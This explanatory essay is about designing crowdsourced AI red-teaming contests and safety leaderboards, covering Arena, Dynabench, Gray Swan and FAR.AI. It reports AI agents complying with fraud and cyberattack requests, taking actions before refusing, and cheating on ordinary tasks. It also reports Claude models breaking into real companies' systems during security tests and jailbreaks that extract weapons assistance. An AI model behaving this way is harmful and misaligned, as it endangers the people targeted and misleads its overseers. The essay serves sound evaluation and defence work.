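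The results may also depend on Arena's harness, the tools and instructions around the model. So far, Arena has randomised only the main model, although it plans to randomise the harness too. In a separate test of 21 combinations of models and harnesses, Arena found that the harness could greatly affect cost even when success rates were similar. The cheapest agent on Arena may therefore not be the cheapest for a company that uses a different harness.

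Finally, ordinary use rarely provokes the worst failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no other incident as serious. At a rate of four in 481 million, there would be about a 1.5% chance of finding even one such incident in the 1.8 million sessions that Arena had analysed by August. The real chance was probably lower, because all four incidents happened in tests in which the models were told to attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards turned off.

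The search also shows how easily rare failures can be missed. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, used an AI agent to find the relevant ones and missed the set containing the fourth incident. To find out how an agent responds to a dangerous request, someone has to send it one. 凤凰网 reported in December 2026 that Arena had begun doing this with requests taken from real conversations.

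## Which designs keep the crowd and still diagnose?

Crowds are good at coming up with questions and attacks that a test designer would never think of. They are much worse at comparing models, because people decide for themselves what to ask, which model to attack and when to stop. Several projects therefore collect questions and attacks from the crowd, and the organisers then run the same ones on every model under controlled conditions.

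### Dynabench: questions written to fool a model

Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench in 2020. *Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) describes how participants wrote questions or sentences for a language model, saw its answer immediately, and tried to make it fail where another person would succeed. Other people checked the apparent failures, and the confirmed ones became a fixed test for later models. The next round could then start with a stronger model.

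The approach grew out of an earlier project that Nie and colleagues describe in *Adversarial NLI* (2020). Each participant got a short passage and a label, such as "contradicts", and wrote a statement that related to the passage in that way. They succeeded if the model picked a different label. In the first round, against the model BERT, a success took on average about three tries and just over three minutes. In the second, against the stronger RoBERTa, it took more than six tries and nearly six minutes.

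Instant feedback makes writing test questions feel like a game, but it gets harder as models improve. Nie and colleagues paid their participants, as did most of the published Dynabench projects, so the results don't show that volunteers would have kept participating. Gray Swan's community still has about 15,000 members, going by its Discord channel, but its chief executive told Kahn that it "definitely would be shrinking" if the company hadn't worked to keep people engaged.

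Tests built this way are also unfair to the model people were trying to fool. For the first-round test, the researchers kept only questions that BERT had answered incorrectly, so BERT scored 0%. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of people's questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the questions that fooled A, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally good. Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that real tests of this kind did lower the fooled model's score disproportionately.

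A milder version of this bias can arise even if nobody targets a particular model. The people who wrote attacks for one of Scale AI's safety tests had practised mainly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledged that this could help or hurt those models' results. They might do better if their developers had trained them on similar attacks, or worse because the attackers knew them better than the other models.

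### Arena-Hard: prompts that the crowd had already written

Arena could build a test from the hundreds of thousands of prompts its visitors had already written for their own purposes. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues describe how they turned 200,000 of these into Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500. Software sorted the prompts into more than 4,000 topics, and a language model scored each prompt on seven criteria, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers chose 250 high-scoring topics and took two prompts from each. Every model answered all 500 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

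This removes two of the problems with live voting, because all the models answer the same questions and the mix of topics no longer depends on who visits. It also costs only about $20 per model. Li and colleagues report that Arena-Hard separated models about three times as well as MT-bench, the older set of 80 questions, and that its scores had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings.

That correlation is impressive, but the researchers checked Arena-Hard by how well it predicted votes, so a high score mainly means that Arena's visitors would probably like the model's answers. Using a fixed set of prompts makes the comparison fairer, though it still measures preference rather than ability. Developers can also train for the test. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, adding Arena data to a small model's training more than doubled its win rate on Arena-Hard.

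A second version followed in 2025, with 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative writing prompts and newer AI judges. *WildBench* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) selected 1,024 tasks from more than a million conversations between people and chatbots. It made the results somewhat more diagnostic by giving the judge a checklist for each task. If a model fails the item "gives the total in euros", a reader learns what went wrong, whereas a lost comparison shows only that the other answer was better overall.

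### Arena's agent safety leaderboard

On 3 December 2026, Arena applied the same idea to safety. 凤凰网 reports that Arena searched 180,000 real conversations between users and AI and picked out 735 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which worked as agents in an isolated test environment with no internet connection or access to real accounts. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had actually helped.

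That comes to 3,675 runs per model and 55,125 in total. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was next at 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most often, at 44.2%.

Arena also counted how often a model complied at least once in five runs of the same request. If every run had the same 15% chance of compliance, this would happen about 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵), but the actual figure was about half that.

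| | Complied per run | Complied at least once in five runs | Expected if all runs were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 15% | 28.8% | 56% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% | 95% |

Compliance must therefore cluster, with some combinations of model and request much riskier than others. Differences between the models can explain only part of this. Their effect would be largest if every model complied either 3.6% or 44.2% of the time, with about 28% of the models at the higher rate to give an average of 15%. Even then, if each model were equally likely to comply with every request, it would comply at least once for about 39% of requests on average. The observed figure is only 28.8%, so the requests matter too. MiniMax's own results also show this, since its 68.3% is far below the 95% expected if it were equally likely to comply with every request.

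The averages fit a simple pattern in which the model complies half the time with 30% of the requests and never with the rest. It would then comply in 15% of all runs, and at least once in five runs for 29% of requests (0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵)). Five more runs per request would raise the 29% by only about one percentage point. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but this one suggests that someone who repeats the same request word for word will soon stop making progress. An attacker who rewords the request might do much better.

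Clustering also makes the scores less precise than they would be with 3,675 independent runs. For a model with a 15% compliance rate, the margin would be about ±1.2 points if the runs were independent and about ±1.9 if the model followed the simple pattern. Even the wider margin is easily small enough to separate Inkling from Kimi, and Kimi from MiniMax.

The breakdowns are more useful than the ranking. The models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests. Their safeguards against fraud may be weaker, or hacking may be harder to help with in a sandbox without internet access. Runs that began with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for runs that began with a written reply. The average compliance rate of 15% implies that about half of all runs began with a tool call.

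This doesn't prove that making agents write before they act would make them safer, because agents may act immediately on the requests that look most harmless. But a developer could easily test it. In 29.5% of cases, the agent had already acted before it refused, so a judge who read only the final message would have missed that action.

### What the safety leaderboard leaves out

Arena calls the leaderboard a preview. It doesn't yet cover closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test in the same way. Nobody replied to the agents when they refused, so the test can't show what a persistent person would achieve. The requests also came from people willing to type them into an AI service, which might exclude careful criminals.

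The compliance rate has two other weaknesses. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score despite being useless. A model that tried to help with a fraud but failed might also look safe, at least until its developer made it more capable.

Other tests suggest how to fix both. *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard for a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart to catch models that refuse too much. It also reports separate scores for how often a model refuses and how much harm it does when it doesn't. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives models credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and tests whether the refusals hold up under common attacks. Arena could write a harmless version of each of its 735 requests, such as a request to test the security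 of one's own website instead of a stranger's.

### Giving every model the same amount of attack

Arena's test gave all 15 models the same number of runs, which is easy when software sends the prompts. In open contests, models rarely get equal numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which covers the 2025 contest, lists 3,497 successful attacks on xAI's Grok 2 and 1,658 on a model labeled Orion. But contestants made 84,657 attempts on Grok 2 and only 35,885 on Orion, so the success rate was slightly higher against Orion (4.6%) than against Grok 2 (4.1%).

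A better way to fix this than strictly capping each person's attempts is to let people attack as much as they like while the site chooses which model they get. Because 50 people made most of the attempts in the second Gray Swan contest, a limit of 500 each would have removed about four-fifths of the total and probably annoyed the best attackers. That contest partly took the choice of model away from participants by shuffling the models and hiding their names, and it still attracted 464 people.

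An organiser can also equalise effort by testing without a crowd. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much it would cost to get four models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the attempts failed with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A price is easier to interpret than a count of successes because it indicates who could afford to break a model's safeguards. But without a crowd, the test misses ideas that an outsider, such as a lawyer in Melbourne, might have and the researchers might not.

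### Keeping the test items hidden

Gray Swan now uses its public contests as a source of attacks for private tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It still runs popular contests, and has held 19 public challenges since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

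Outsiders can't check whether hidden items are fair, and some developers may have already seen part of the test. In earlier contests, AI companies received the attacks on their own models, and the same may be true of attacks that Gray Swan later puts into its benchmarks.

These contests can also be discouraging. In one set of the tracker's results, covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) ever broke a model. This is a good reason to offer beginners' challenges, as Gray Swan does between its main events. Its chief executive told Kahn that an undergraduate with no technical background could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

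### Fixing the rules in advance

An organiser who chooses the test items after seeing the models' answers can unintentionally bias the result. Scale AI therefore had its prompts selected by a member of its safety team who hadn't written any of them or seen any model's responses. It doesn't report how much difference this made. The selection method couldn't have affected public participation, because trained red-teamers rather than the public wrote the prompts.

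Setting the rules in advance is harder with an open crowd because participants will find the loopholes. They did at DEF CON in 2024, and the judges had to change the prizes during the event. A short trial with a few dozen people would expose most of these problems before the contest, while the rules are still easy to change.

### Reporting separate scores

A single rank hides what kind of failure a model is prone to. The newest results in the Gray Swan tracker show why this matters:

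| Model | Breaks on chemical weapons | Breaks on biological weapons | Runs with cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps are very different. Neon's rate is about twice Astra's for biological weapons and ten times for cheating. A company that wants an agent to write software should care much more about the last column than the first two.

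Narrow tests can also separate models that look alike on a general ranking. BullshitBench measures whether a model objects to a question with a nonsensical premise or answers as if the premise made sense. Arena ran it on more than 80 models in March 2026, and the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across models.

Separate scores needn't discourage anyone from taking part, since they change only how the results are handled. But they are less exciting to read about than a winner. Gray Swan compromises by naming the hardest and easiest models to break in each contest. In the contest that ended on 27 November 2026, the hardest was GPT-6.1 Terra, which broke in 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which broke in 11.4%.

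### Paying for new findings

In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, a contestant got no extra points for breaking the same model twice in the same scenario. The rule encouraged people to try another model or scenario after a success, but it rewarded coverage more than originality. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, one trick could in theory earn 968 points for each contestant who used it.

DEF CON 2024 came closer to paying for discoveries by offering its largest prizes for evidence of a systematic failure. The organisers got usable results, but participants filed an average of 0.4 reports each, compared with 2.8 submissions each the year before, when a single conversation was enough. The events differed in other ways too, but asking for more evidence will almost certainly reduce the number of people who finish.

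### A worked design for $50,000

Suppose an organiser has $50,000 and wants to know which of five AI agents a company can most safely trust with its email and customer files. She expects a few hundred volunteers of very mixed ability. She could divide the money like this:

| Stage | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rules and try them out | $5,000 | Whether the scoring works |
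| 2. Open contest | $18,000 | Which kinds of failure exist |
| 3. Sort and repeat the attacks | $9,000 | How many methods are distinct and repeatable |
| 4. Controlled test | $6,000 | How often each agent fails, and how often it refuses harmless work |
| 5. Equal time with skilled attackers | $9,000 | How well each agent resists people who adapt |
| 6. Retest after six months | $3,000 | Whether developers fixed the weakness or only blocked known attacks |

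In the first stage, she defines a failure as something software can check, such as a customer's record leaving the system, and writes down which comparisons she will publish. A few dozen people then try to win prizes without exposing a real weakness, and she closes the loopholes they find.

The contest is open to anyone. The site assigns each participant an unnamed agent at random and keeps the number of attempts on the five agents roughly equal. The contest pays $70 for each new method, up to 200 methods, and $10 for a participant's first success, up to 400 people. For comparison, Gray Swan (2025) paid an average of about $2.77 per success in its spring contest, but many of those successes used the same ideas. The public scoreboard shows who has found the most new methods. It doesn't rank the agents, because that would tempt people to focus on whichever one looked weakest.

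Reviewers then rerun the submissions and group them by method. At $50 an hour, $9,000 buys 180 hours. If 2,000 submissions take four minutes each, about 47 hours remain for writing a harmless counterpart to each of the 200 methods. Ideally, 40 of the methods come from attacks on each agent. A robust agent may yield fewer, which is informative if people attacked it as often as the others.

For the controlled test, she runs 200 attacks and 200 harmless tasks five times on each of the five agents, for a total of 10,000 runs at perhaps 60 cents each. To avoid the bias that affected Dynabench, she compares any two agents only on the attacks that people developed against the other three. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark could have used the same rule to avoid penalising the models that took part in the contest behind it.

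This leaves about 120 attacks for each comparison. If failures cluster as they did in Arena's test, she can reliably detect a gap of about 10 percentage points, but not 3. The gaps may well be large enough to detect, since Zou estimates that between 15% and 50% of attacks on one model also work on another. She could save some money by ending a comparison once the result is clear, as Kaggle's scheduler does.

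Repeating the attacks is worthwhile mainly because it is cheap. Assuming the same pattern of clustering, running each attack five times instead of once adds about as much precision as collecting 180 more methods. The extra runs cost $2,400, while the extra methods would cost about $12,500 in prizes alone.

In the fifth stage, the 30 best contestants each spend an hour attacking each agent, in random order, for $60 an hour. Since the same people attack all five agents, differences in skill can't favour one of them. She reports how many of the 30 broke each agent and how long it took them. If nobody breaks an agent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of similar people who would break it in an hour, which is weak evidence of what a criminal could do in a month.

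After the controlled test, she publishes half the attacks and keeps the rest private. She also needs the developers to agree not to train on her test traffic, or they could learn the private attacks from their logs. Six months later, she runs both halves again on the newest version of each agent. If an agent's failure rate falls from 30% to 5% on the published attacks but only to 25% on the private ones, its developer has mostly taught it to recognise the published attacks. If both rates fall to 5%, the developer has probably fixed something more general.

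The results would appear in separate columns, with no overall winner. If the organiser also wanted to know which agent people most enjoyed using, she could show the agents' work to a representative panel and add the panel's preferences as another column. A public vote would be cheaper, and she could publish a certificate stating how many forged votes its result could withstand, but neither the vote nor the certificate would show whether the customer files were safe.
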